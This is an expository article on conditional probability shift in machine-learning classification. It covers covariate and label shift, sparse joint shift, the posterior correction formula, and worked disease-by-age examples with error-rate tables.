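# Conditional probability shift in classification: when the link between label and attribute changes

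## Training data, target data and the need for an assumption

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier learns from and the data it later classifies. A classifier is a function that assigns each case to a class, such as "ill" or "healthy" for a patient, or "spam" or "not spam" for an e-mail. Textbook theory assumes that both sets of data come from one population, but *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) describes this as rare in practice. A hospital may buy a diagnostic model trained on patients in another city, or keep using an old model after an epidemic has begun. Conditional probability shift is a form of distribution shift in which the link between the class and some attribute changes, as when a disease becomes rarer among the young and more common among the old.

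### Source, target and Bayes' rule

The labelled training examples come from the source distribution, p, and the unlabelled cases to be classified come from the target distribution, q. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, illustrate this setting with heart disease. The source data come from a hospital in Budapest and include each patient's age, cholesterol level and diagnosis. The target data come from a hospital in Long Beach, California, where the patients are older on average, and include only age and cholesterol level.

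The label y is the class to predict. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, split the features into two parts. The attribute z is the feature, or the few features, whose relation to the label may change, and x is the rest. In their medical example, y is a disease, z is an age category and x is the symptoms. The vertical bar means "given", so p(y|z) is the probability of the disease in the source population given the patient's age category.

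The overall share of a class, p(y) in the source and q(y) in the target, is its prior. Its probability once the features are known, p(y|x,z) or q(y|x,z), is its posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(y|x,z) = p(x,z|y) × p(y) / p(x,z)

Take fever as the only feature and leave age aside for the moment. Suppose that 80 percent of ill people and 20 percent of healthy people have a fever. The probability that a person with a fever is ill then depends on how common the illness is:

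- if 10 percent of the population is ill: 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31
- if 30 percent is ill: 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The illness produces fever exactly as often in both lines. Only the prior differs, and the posterior doubles.

### From a probability to a decision

To be right as often as possible, a classifier should pick the class with the highest posterior, because among cases with the same features, the fraction it gets right equals the posterior of the class it picks. With two classes, this means using a threshold of one half, which *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) calls a "famous result". This rule classifies a person with a fever as healthy in the first population above, where the posterior probability of illness is 0.31, and as ill in the second, where it is 0.63.

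Accuracy is a poor goal when one class is rare. In the first population, even a person with a fever is more likely healthy than ill, so the most accurate rule declares everybody healthy. This rule is right 90 percent of the time but finds none of the ill. Many studies therefore use balanced accuracy, which *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (Ma, Lyu and Zhang, 2026) defines for two classes as the average of the share of positives found and the share of negatives correctly identified. Declaring everybody healthy finds 0 percent of the ill and correctly identifies 100 percent of the healthy, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent. Declaring people ill if they have a fever has a balanced accuracy of 80 percent, although its plain accuracy is lower than the first rule's, at 80 percent compared with 90 percent.

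Maximizing balanced accuracy instead of accuracy moves the threshold from one half to the prior. Calling all cases with features (x,z) ill adds half of p(x,z|ill) to the balanced accuracy, and calling them healthy adds half of p(x,z|healthy), so the better choice is the class in which those features are more common. By Bayes' rule, the features are more common among the ill exactly when the posterior of illness exceeds its prior. In the first population, the person with a fever has a posterior of 0.31, which is above the prior of 0.1, and now counts as ill. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) treats this threshold as common knowledge, and Teisseyre and Mielniczuk use it in their experiments because one class in their data is usually much rarer than the other. On target data the right threshold is the target prior q(y), which nobody has observed. A shift can therefore cause wrong predictions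 by changing the posterior, the threshold or both.

### Why an unrestricted shift has no correction

Suppose a developer has labelled source data, plenty of unlabelled target data and no other knowledge. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its section *Environment and Distribution Shift*, uses pictures of cats and dogs to show why this is not enough. Consider two target populations whose pictures have the same distribution as the source pictures, q(x,z) = p(x,z). Nothing has changed in the first population, while every label in the second has flipped from cat to dog or from dog to cat. The two populations yield the same unlabelled pictures, so any algorithm must return the same classifier for both. If that classifier is wrong on 5 percent of the pictures in the unchanged population, it is wrong on 95 percent in the flipped one. The two error rates always add up to one, so an algorithm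 can lower one only by raising the other.

The same problem arises in cases less far-fetched than swapped cats and dogs. In the first fever population, 26 people in 100 have a fever and 8 of those 26 are ill. Suppose that 26 people in 100 also have a fever in the target population. Anywhere from 0 to 26 of them could be ill, as could anywhere from 0 to 74 of the others, and someone who sees only who has a fever could not tell these populations apart. More unlabelled data would make the estimate of 26 percent more precise but would not narrow either range. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk therefore call the task "clearly impossible" without an assumption about how p and q are related, and Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, says the same of predicting the target labels or even their overall distribution.

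A gap in the source data creates a separate obstacle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a short proof using two labelling rules that are opposite in a region of the feature space where the source has no cases and agree everywhere else. The source data fit both rules equally well, so an algorithm that learns from them returns the same predictor for both, and that predictor makes errors in the region under at least one of the rules. The textbook describes a practical version of this problem. A startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students as its healthy controls. The two sets of samples were easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormone levels and much else besides the disease. But the data included hardly any healthy older men, whom the test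 would have to distinguish from patients.

An assumption about the shift has to come with some overlap between source and target. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports a theorem showing that when the features of the two populations lie too far apart, an adaptation algorithm can have an error above one half with probability above one half. This can happen even if the posterior is the same in both populations and a single classifier does well on both.

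### Covariate shift and label shift

Two assumptions dominate the literature. Each freezes one part of the joint distribution of features and label and lets the other part move.

Under **covariate shift** the distribution of the features changes and the posterior does not:

q(x,z) ≠ p(x,z), but q(y|x,z) = p(y|x,z)

"Covariate" is the statistician's word for a feature. Amos Storkey gives an example of covariate shift in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban then changes how much people smoke. The risk that goes with any given habit stays the same, since one person's risk does not fall when other people quit.

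Under **label shift**, also called prior probability shift, the prior changes and the distribution of all features given the label does not:

q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x,z|y) = p(x,z|y)

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a clinic with a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1 percent of patients had pneumonia, and for months the detector flags about that share. In January it flags 5 percent. Pneumonia has become more common, but X-rays of patients who have it look the same as before. The true rate may well be above 5 percent, because the detector still relies on the old prior when an image is ambiguous.

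Covariate shift and label shift each have a usual causal interpretation, which Lipton and colleagues trace to *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012). Covariate shift suits problems in which the features cause the label. For example, smoking causes cancer, and a change in how many people smoke does not change how smoking causes it. Label shift suits problems in which the label causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. These interpretations help in judging which assumption is plausible, but neither definition requires them. Diagnosis from symptoms and age does not fit either interpretation neatly, because the disease causes the symptoms but not the age. Conditional probability shift is meant for such mixed cases.

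In the fever example, the estimated number of ill people depends heavily on which assumption is made. In the source population, 10 percent are ill and 26 percent have a fever. In the target population, 38 percent have a fever. Under label shift, 30 percent of the target population is ill, because 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. Under covariate shift, the posterior probabilities of illness stay at 0.31 with a fever and 0.03 without, so about 13 percent of the target population is ill. Both assumptions fit the unlabelled data perfectly, but their estimates of the outbreak's size differ by more than a factor of two. They also lead to different conclusions about whether a person with a fever is more likely ill or healthy.

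The choice between assuming label shift and assuming covariate shift has to be based on something other than the unlabelled data, and Kouw and Loog say that nobody can verify either assumption in practice. The best basis is knowledge of how the sample was collected. Lemberger and Panico connect label shift with training sets in which cases were selected by label, for instance an equal number from each class, and covariate shift with training sets in which some kinds of case were harder to obtain than others. Where the population itself has changed, there is no sampling plan to consult. Tasche attributes the popularity of the two assumptions to their intuitive appeal and ease of computation, and notes the criticism that neither is enough for many common tasks.

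### Calibration, importance weights and EM

The methods that build on such assumptions share a few tools, including calibration. A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the patients to whom it assigns a 0.3 probability of illness, three in ten are ill. Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. A classifier that assigns the prior of 0.1 to every patient is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) divides the squared error of a probability forecast into a calibration loss and a refinement loss, and the constant forecast does badly only on the refinement loss.

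A classifier is also calibrated only relative to a particular population. One that gives people with a fever a 0.31 probability of being ill is calibrated where 10 percent of people are ill, but its estimate is far too low where 30 percent are. Several corrections rescale the source posteriors, so any error in those probabilities carries over into the result. For this reason, *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends calibrating a classifier on held-out source data before adapting it to the target.

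An importance weight is the ratio of an example's target probability to its source probability, q(x,z,y) / p(x,z,y). Weighting source examples by this ratio turns averages over the source data into estimates of averages over the target population, so a developer can use source data to train a classifier for the target population. Computing the full ratio requires target labels, which are missing. An assumption about the shift simplifies the ratio because the part of the distribution that stays fixed cancels. Under covariate shift the weight is q(x,z)/p(x,z), which requires only features. Under label shift it is q(y)/p(y), which still requires finding the unknown q(y). For example, if label shift raises the share of ill people from 10 to 30 percent, each ill person in the source data counts three times and each healthy person 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 times, so 100 source cases with 10 ill people count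 as 30 ill and 70 healthy.

Weighting cannot make up for cases missing from the source data. Where the source probability is zero and the target probability is not, the ratio is infinite and there is no source example to weight. Even where the source probability is small but not zero, a few examples can receive very large weights. Kouw and Loog warn that the classifier then concentrates on those few, ignores the others and often generalises badly.

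The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm is a general method for fitting a statistical model when part of the data is missing, here the target labels. It starts from a guess at the model's parameters and alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses Bayes' rule and the current parameters to compute the probability of every possible label for each unlabelled case. The maximisation step refits the parameters by counting or ordinary regression, as if the labels were known, but treats the probabilities as fractional labels. A patient with a posterior of 0.31, for example, counts as 0.31 of an ill person and 0.69 of a healthy one. The new parameters give new probabilities, and the two steps repeat until the values converge.

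No round of EM lowers the likelihood of the observed data, which is the probability that the model assigns to the features actually seen. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk prove this for their own setting. However, EM can settle at a point that is not the overall maximum. And if two sets of parameters give the observed features the same probability, as the rival accounts of the feverish population did, the likelihood gives no basis for choosing between them.

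## What conditional probability shift is and how it differs from other shifts

Label shift would describe an epidemic well if the disease spread evenly through the population. It does not describe a disease that becomes more common among the old and rarer among the young, because a patient's age then carries different information about the diagnosis than it did in the source data. Conditional probability shift (CPS) is an assumption made for such cases. The probability of the label given the attribute changes, and the distribution of the remaining features given label and attribute does not:

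q(y|z) ≠ p(y|z), but q(x|y,z) = p(x|y,z)

In the medical example, the disease rate can rise in some age groups and fall in others. Among people of the same age and disease status, symptoms are the same as before, on average.

### Which part of the distribution changes

Any joint distribution of attribute, label and remaining features is a product of three factors:

p(x,z,y) = p(z) × p(y|z) × p(x|y,z)

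The product describes a way of generating patients. The first factor determines a patient's age, the second whether a patient of that age is ill, and the third which symptoms appear, given age and illness. CPS changes the second factor and keeps the third fixed. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk also let the first factor change, so the population may grow older or younger. The table shows what happens to each factor and to the posterior under CPS and the shifts closest to it.

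| Shift | Attribute | Label given attribute | Remaining features given label and attribute | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | can change | can change | can change | same |
| Label shift | usually changes | changes | same | changes |
| CPS | same | changes | same | changes |
| CPS with a changed attribute distribution | changes | changes | same | changes |
| Changed attribute distribution alone | changes | same | same | same |

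Covariate shift fits this scheme badly because it keeps the posterior fixed, and the posterior is not one of the three factors. All three factors can change under covariate shift, as long as the changes together leave the posterior the same.

Label shift is a special case of CPS. It multiplies the odds of illness (the ratio of ill to healthy people) by the same number in every age group. Under CPS, the multiplier can differ between age groups. Label shift usually changes the age distribution too, because a population with more ill people has more people of the ages at which the disease is common.

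A change in p(z) alone, shown in the last row of the table, does not harm classification. Within one age group, the posterior is proportional to p(y|z) × p(x|y,z), which does not include p(z). Teisseyre and Mielniczuk therefore exclude such a change from their definition.

### An example with two age groups

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk illustrate CPS with a disease and two age groups of equal size, people over 40 and everyone else. In the source population, 40 percent of the older group and 20 percent of the younger group are ill. In the target population, the rates are 50 percent and 10 percent. They suggest this could happen where disease prevention for the elderly is poor.

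To make this a classification problem, suppose x is a single symptom. The table below uses made-up symptom rates, which are the same in both populations under the CPS assumption. The other columns show how many members each group has in a population of 1,000.

| Group | Source | Target | Share with the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and ill | 200 | 250 | 0.9 |
| Old and healthy | 300 | 250 | 0.3 |
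| Young and ill | 100 | 50 | 0.6 |
| Young and healthy | 400 | 450 | 0.1 |

Both populations have 300 ill people, so the prior is 0.3 in each. A health authority that tracked only total cases would see no difference between them.

This is not label shift, which changes the prior and keeps the distribution of features given the label. Here the prior is constant and that distribution changes, because old people's share of the ill rises from 2/3 (200 of 300) in the source population to 5/6 (250 of 300) in the target population. The odds of illness rise from 2/3 to 1 among the old, a factor of 1.5, and fall from 1/4 to 1/9 among the young, a factor of 4/9. Label shift would multiply both odds by the same factor.

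Leaving age out of the data would not restore label shift. In the source population, 240 of the 300 ill people have the symptom, or 80 percent. In the target population, 255 of the 300 do, or 85 percent. The symptom's rate is the same as before among the old ill and among the young ill, but the overall rate rises because more of the ill are old and the disease produces the symptom more often in old people.

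It is also not covariate shift, because the posterior probability of illness changes. Among young people with the symptom, 60 are ill and 40 are healthy in the source population, so the posterior is 0.6. In the target population, 30 are ill and 45 are healthy, so the posterior is 0.4. Among old people with the symptom, the posterior rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

### Where the idea came from

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) introduced this invariance before it was called conditional probability shift. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, they named it sparse joint shift (SJS). They wanted to estimate how much a model's accuracy had changed after deployment, without target labels, and to find the features behind the change. In their example, a model predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, the share who leave has risen in some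 states and dropped in others. Within each state, the other features of customers who leave are distributed as before, and so are those of customers who stay. State has the same role here as age in the medical example.

Under SJS, the joint distribution of the label and a few features can change in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features given those few and the label stays the same. The definition requires only that such a small set of features exists, so SEES, the method of Chen and colleagues, has to find the set as well as estimate the shift. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk assume that the analyst has already chosen z. They also drop the requirement that z be small compared with x, although they expect it to be small in practice.

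SJS assumes less when the shifting set contains more features. Tasche (2023), in *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, describes two extremes. If the set is empty, SJS is label shift. If it contains all the features, SJS holds nothing constant and allows every shift. He also proves that if SJS holds for one set of features, it holds for every larger set that includes it. For instance, if the joint distribution of symptoms and sex given illness and age stays the same, so does the distribution of symptoms given illness, age and sex. An analyst who is unsure whether sex matters can add it to the attribute without making a true assumption false, but the assumption then rules out less. Tasche also compares SJS with other invariance assumptions, including factorizable joint shift, which keeps the ratios of the classes' feature densities the same up to constant factors.

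Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, reached the same invariance while working on a different problem. A neural network trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays can learn to rely on signs of a patient's demographic group and then perform worse in a hospital with different patients. A common response is to train a classifier that ignores these signs. Sun and colleagues prefer to keep the information and update it, because they argue that knowing how common a disease is in the patient's group helps with the diagnosis when the image is ambiguous.

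To do so, they combine label and attribute into one expanded label, with values such as "old and ill", and assume label shift for this expanded label. This means the shares of the four groups can change, but the images within each group look the same as before. Their method needs the attribute only in the source data, whereas Teisseyre and Mielniczuk also observe it in the target data. Sun and colleagues also point to earlier methods that make the same assumption, including several that train classifiers to be insensitive to the attribute.

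Teisseyre and Mielniczuk introduced the name "conditional probability shift" in March 2025. They present it as the part of SJS that matters for classification. They call SEES the only earlier method for SJS they know of, although the method of Sun and colleagues relies on the same invariance. As of January 2026, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk's preprint had one version and no journal reference, and it appears to have no direct follow-up. Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2026) returned to changes in the prior in *Prior shift estimation for positive unlabeled data*, which covers data where only some positive cases are labeled.

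### Concept shift and conditional shift

Two established terms are easy to confuse with CPS, partly because they overlap with it. The first, concept shift, usually means that the posterior changes. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, a 2025 paper on medical prediction, adds the condition that the feature distribution stays stable. The swap of cats and dogs in the previous section satisfies both definitions.

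The posterior changes under CPS too, but in a restricted way. The age example has four posteriors, one for each combination of age group and symptom. Each can take any value under concept shift, but under CPS only the two disease rates are free, and Bayes' rule gives all four posteriors from them. A change in the disease rates also affects the unlabelled data. The share of old people with the symptom rises from 54 to 60 percent, and the share of young people with it falls from 20 to 15 percent. The example is therefore a concept shift only in the broad sense.

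Zhang and co-authors used the term "conditional shift" in 2013 for a change in the distribution of the features given the label. In CPS, "conditional" refers instead to the probability of the label given the attribute. The older usage is still current. For example, *TAFFY* (2026), which presents a prediction model for tabular data, generates conditional shifts by reweighting the examples within each class while keeping the class shares fixed.

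By that definition, the age example is also a conditional shift, because age is one of the features, the ill are older in the target population, and the prior is unchanged. But a conditional shift can change the features within a class in any way, whereas under CPS the change in the age distribution must account for every such change. A conditional shift in which the disease began to cause different symptoms in old people would violate CPS.

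### How often the link changes in real data

Several studies have measured how much of a classifier's loss of accuracy on new data comes from a changed posterior. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues used five tabular datasets, of which three came from US Census surveys, one from traffic accident records and one from taxi records. They trained classifiers on data from one place or year, tested them on data from another, and examined 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points.

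To find the cause of each drop, they compared the source and target populations on cases with features common in both. Any difference in accuracy on these matched cases reflects a difference in the posterior. They attributed the rest of the drop to the changed distribution of the features. In their main analysis, the difference in the posterior accounted for more than half of the drop in 87 percent of the pairs, but their introduction gives the figure as 80 percent.

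The share of the drop explained by the changed posterior varied widely. Between New York and Bogotá, the changed posterior explained all of a 16-point drop in the taxi data. Between California and Puerto Rico, it explained 89 percent of a 10-point drop in predicting income. But it explained only 13 percent of a 6-point drop when a classifier trained on health insurance data from 2010 was tested on data from 2017. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), an expanded version of the study, again found that changed posteriors were the most common kind of shift, across 8 datasets and 172 pairs.

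Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the reason. Disease rates, for example, may depend on unrecorded lifestyle or social conditions that differ between places. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives the same explanation and contrasts tables with images, which people label consistently wherever they come from.

These percentages cover only pairs with a large loss of accuracy, most of which compare places with different economies, so they do not show how often the posterior changes across all shifts. Liu and colleagues got a different result on five common benchmarks when they trained a classifier on the largest demographic group by sex and race and tested it on the smallest. Its error rate was close to the lowest that the same type of classifier could achieve on the smallest group, which suggests that the posterior was much the same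 in both groups.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, emphasise the prior instead. They collected 15 real prediction tasks, in which the accuracy of a well-tuned standard model fell by between 1 and 34 percentage points on the target data. Across tasks and models, source accuracy and the change in the label's distribution together accounted for 99 percent of the variation in target accuracy. They chose only tasks with a significant change in accuracy, so we cannot use their collection to estimate how common harmful shifts are either. Their finding is also not evidence for label shift over CPS, because the prior can change under both. Their measure would not detect a shift like the one in the age example, which leaves the prior at 0.3.

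For CPS, it matters whether the change in the posterior can be traced to a few features. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) examines two real cases. A model that predicted hospital readmission lost accuracy when applied to heart failure patients, mainly because of covariate shift. A model that predicted who has public health insurance fell from 84 percent accuracy in Nebraska to 66 percent in Louisiana, mainly because the link between features and label differed. Annual income contributed most to that difference, perhaps because living costs differ between the two states. Liu and colleagues also found a concentrated change between California and Puerto Rico. The link between features and income differed strongly for college-educated people in business and education jobs.

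Both findings suggest that a small attribute z can sometimes capture much of the change. However, none of these studies tested whether the remaining features kept their distribution given the label and attribute, as CPS also assumes. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk did not test this on natural shifts either. They created the shift in their hospital data by selecting patients according to diagnosis and age or sex, so the invariance held by design.

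### When the assumption is plausible

The invariance is plausible when the cause of the shift affects the remaining features only through the label and the attribute. Sun and colleagues describe such a cause as a hidden variable, for instance the hospital. One hospital may have older patients than another, and more of its old patients may be ill, but an X-ray of an ill patient of a given age looks the same in both. Poor disease prevention for the elderly is another such cause, because it makes more old people ill without changing what the illness does to them.

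A new X-ray scanner breaks the assumption that q(x|y,z) = p(x|y,z), because it changes the images of ill and healthy people of every age even if the disease rates are constant. A new variant of the disease with different symptoms also breaks the assumption, because "ill" then refers to a different condition in the target data.

Whether the CPS assumption holds can depend on why the disease rate is higher. Suppose the target population in the age example has 250 ill old people because a screening programme found 50 mild cases that doctors would previously have missed. If 90 percent of the other 200 have the symptom but only 40 percent of the mild cases do, then 180 + 20 = 200 of the 250 have it. The symptom rate among the old and ill is now 0.8 instead of 0.9, so the CPS assumption is false even though the disease rates are the same as in the original example.

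Features that cause the disease can violate the invariance. Suppose smoking is one of the remaining features x, and the disease becomes rarer among the young because fewer of them smoke. The share of smokers among young people with the disease then falls, so the invariance fails. Moving smoking from x to the attribute z solves the problem. If the risk for smokers and non-smokers of each age has stayed the same, only the distribution of z has changed, and the posterior is unaffected.

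Enlarging the attribute can also help with the scanner, provided the source data include images from both types of scanner. If the new scanner appears only in the target data, we can't learn from the source data what an ill or healthy patient looks like on it. A drawback of a larger attribute is that there are more disease rates to estimate and fewer remaining features to estimate them from. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk leave open how to choose z from data and how well corrections work when the invariance holds only approximately.

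## When a source-trained classifier stays reliable

A conditional probability shift does not always harm a classifier. Two calculations, both based on the CPS assumption, show when it does. One gives the target posterior of each case, and the other gives the classifier's error rate over the whole target population. In the example with two age groups, the uncorrected classifier outputs the true source posteriors and classifies a person as ill if the posterior exceeds one half, so it classifies everyone with the symptom as ill and everyone else as healthy.

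### The posterior correction formula

Bayes' rule holds within each stratum, the set of all cases with one attribute value, such as all old people:

q(y|x,z) = q(x|y,z) × q(y|z) / q(x|z)

The same equation holds in the source population with p in place of q. Dividing the target equation by the source equation gives

q(y|x,z) / p(y|x,z) = [q(x|y,z) / p(x|y,z)] × [q(y|z) / p(y|z)] × [p(x|z) / q(x|z)]

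Under CPS, q(x|y,z) / p(x|y,z) equals one. The ratio p(x|z) / q(x|z) does not involve the label, so it multiplies the posteriors of all classes by the same number. This leaves

q(y|x,z) ∝ p(y|x,z) × q(y|z) / p(y|z)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of the products over all classes gives probabilities that add up to one.

For a young person with the symptom, the source posterior is 0.6 for ill and 0.4 for healthy. The disease rate among the young falls from 20 to 10 percent. Multiplying each posterior by the ratio of the new rate to the old rate for that label gives 0.6 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.30 for ill and 0.4 × 0.9/0.8 = 0.45 for healthy. Dividing the first product by the sum of both gives a target posterior of illness of 0.30/0.75 = 0.4, which agrees with the direct count of 30 ill and 45 healthy people.

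Tasche derived this result for sparse joint shift in 2023 and suggested calling it the "conditional posterior correction formula". Teisseyre and Mielniczuk prove it for CPS in the first theorem of their paper, using the argument above. The result extends an older formula for label shift, from Saerens and colleagues and from Elkan, which uses the ratio of the priors, q(y)/p(y), for every instance.

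*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) had already given a version of the correction for every kind of shift. It multiplies the source posterior by q(y)/p(y) and by a second ratio, which compares how common the case's features are within class y in the two populations. The second ratio generally can't be observed without target labels. Under CPS, it depends only on the attribute z, so the product of the two ratios is q(y|z)/p(y|z), apart from a factor that is the same for every class.

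A developer can estimate p(y|x,z) and p(y|z) from the source data, so the only unknown in the formula is q(y|z). The formula doesn't require p(z), q(z), or a model of how symptoms or images arise. It does require overlap, because if the source data contained no ill young people, p(y|z) would be zero for them and the ratio would be undefined.

### Which decisions change

With two classes, the formula is simpler in terms of odds. In each stratum, the shift multiplies everyone's odds of illness by the same number, namely the factor by which the odds have changed in the stratum as a whole. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

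log [q(ill|x,z) / q(healthy|x,z)] = log [p(ill|x,z) / p(healthy|x,z)] + δ(z)

δ(z) = log [q(ill|z) / q(healthy|z)] − log [p(ill|z) / p(healthy|z)]

The offset δ(z) depends on a person's age but not on their symptoms. In the example, the factor of 1.5 for old people gives an offset of about +0.41, and the factor of 4/9 for young people gives about −0.81.

The shift gives everyone in a stratum the same offset, so it never changes the ranking of two people of the same age, but it can reverse the ranking of two people of different ages. For example, among people without the symptom, the source posterior is 0.10 for the young and 0.09 for the old, while the target posterior is 0.05 for the young and 0.125 for the old.

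A decision changes only if the offset moves the posterior across the threshold. For old people, target odds above 1 correspond to source odds above 1/1.5 = 2/3, or a source posterior above 0.4, so the right decision changes from healthy to ill when the source posterior is between 0.4 and 0.5. For young people, the source odds must exceed 9/4, or a source posterior of 0.69, so the right decision changes from ill to healthy when the source posterior is between 0.5 and 0.69. Outside these two ranges, the uncorrected classifier makes the best decision even though its probabilities are wrong.

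The old people in the example have source posteriors of 0.67 and 0.09, both outside their band. For young people, the posterior is 0.10 without the symptom, which is outside their band, and 0.60 with it, which is inside. The uncorrected classifier classifies young people with the symptom as ill, but most of them are healthy in the target population.

The bands depend on the threshold. To maximize balanced accuracy, a developer sets the threshold to the prior, which is 0.3 in both populations. The bands then run from 0.22 to 0.30 for the old and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the young, and nobody in the example falls inside either. The classifier therefore remains optimal for balanced accuracy after the shift, although it is no longer optimal for accuracy.

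### How the error rate changes

For any fixed classifier, the error rate within a group, such as old and healthy people, depends only on the distribution of the remaining features in that group. CPS keeps this distribution the same, so each group has the same error rate in both populations. The overall error rate is the average of the group error rates, weighted by the groups' shares:

target error = sum over all groups of q(y,z) × (error rate in the group)

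The classifier is wrong about ill people without the symptom and healthy people with it. The table shows its errors in a population of 1,000.

| Group | Error rate | Errors in source | Errors in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and ill | 0.1 | 20 | 25 |
| Old and healthy | 0.3 | 90 | 75 |
| Young and ill | 0.4 | 40 | 20 |
| Young and healthy | 0.1 | 40 | 45 |
| Everyone | | 190 | 165 |

The error rate falls from 0.19 to 0.165 because the two groups with high error rates have shrunk, but the classifier is no longer the best available. It labels all 75 young people with the symptom as ill, which is wrong for 45 of them. Labelling them healthy would be wrong for only 30 and would lower the overall error rate to 0.15. A hospital that checked the classifier's accuracy after the shift would see an improvement and might conclude that the classifier needed no correction.

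Suppose instead that the disease rate becomes 30 percent at every age. The classifier then makes 15 + 105 + 60 + 35 = 215 errors, so its error rate rises from 0.19 to 0.215. But every posterior stays on the same side of one half, so no other classifier using age and the symptom would do better.

### Decisions, probabilities and accuracy figures

A classifier can thus be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another. Its decisions may be optimal, its probabilities may be calibrated, or its accuracy on source data may still describe its performance after the shift. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested all three under label shift. They trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks and then varied the class shares in the test data until the most common class was ten times as common as the rarest.

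Calibration error generally grew with the shift. Recalibrating the networks to the new class proportions reduced their decision error rate by an average of 25 percent. Accuracy on the original test data differed from accuracy on the shifted data by up to 0.18 for the uncorrected networks and up to 0.41 for the recalibrated ones, so the original accuracy figure is unreliable even after recalibration. Few researchers seem to take such shifts into account. Of 53 publications that used the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), an expanded version of the work, again reports severe effects on calibration, thresholds and performance figures.

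Godau and colleagues update the accuracy figure by weighting each class's error rate by that class's share in the new population. This is the average above with classes in place of groups. Under CPS, class shares are not enough to update the figure. In the age example, they are the same in both populations, so this method would give the old error rate of 0.19 instead of the new rate of 0.165.

The next table lists four conditions under which an uncorrected classifier remains reliable in at least one respect. The last row applies to any classifier with equal error rates, and the others apply to a classifier that has learned the source posteriors well.

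| Condition | Decisions | Probabilities | Accuracy figure from source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease rate at each age is unchanged | Best possible | Correct | Can be wrong |
| Shift is small compared with the margins | Best possible | Slightly wrong | Can be wrong |
| Features almost determine the label | Nearly all best possible | Nearly correct | Nearly correct unless a rare group grows |
| Error rates are equal across ages within each class, and the prior is unchanged | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Correct |

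### Unchanged disease rates

As the previous section explained, the posteriors stay correct if only p(z) changes, but the average error can still change. The classifier's error rate is 0.22 among the old and 0.16 among the young in the source population, so a target population with 80 percent old people has an error rate of 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.208. The classifier performs worse because a larger share of the cases are difficult, and no correction can reduce the error.

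The prior also changes in this population, from 0.30 to 0.36, although the disease rate at each age does not. A rise in total cases therefore does not prove that a harmful shift has occurred. A developer who uses the prior as the threshold for balanced accuracy needs to update that threshold, but not the posteriors.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, describes a similar pattern in medical forecasts. When a model predicts a future illness from its causes, a change in the mix of patients leaves the calibration of a perfectly calibrated model intact. But it usually changes how well the model separates people who will become ill from those who will not. Diagnosis from symptoms has the reverse pattern when only the disease's prevalence changes: separation is stable and calibration is not. Under CPS, the pattern for diagnosis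 holds within each stratum.

Van Amsterdam tested his theory on 1,170 published validation studies of 342 cardiovascular models. As he expected, the ability to separate patients varied more for models that forecast illness than for models that diagnosed it, but this is weak evidence because only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models. He argues that a model has passed a more convincing test if either calibration or separation changes in a new hospital while the other stays stable. If both are stable, the new hospital may just have had similar patients.

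### Small shifts and wide margins

A small offset can change a decision only if the margin, the distance between the posterior and the threshold, is small. If the shift multiplies the odds in a stratum by r, no posterior in that stratum can change by more than |√r − 1| / (√r + 1). This limit is 0.2 for the young, with r = 4/9, and about 0.1 for the old, with r = 1.5. A posterior changes by the full limit when its old and new values are equally far from one half, on opposite sides, as they are for young people with the symptom.

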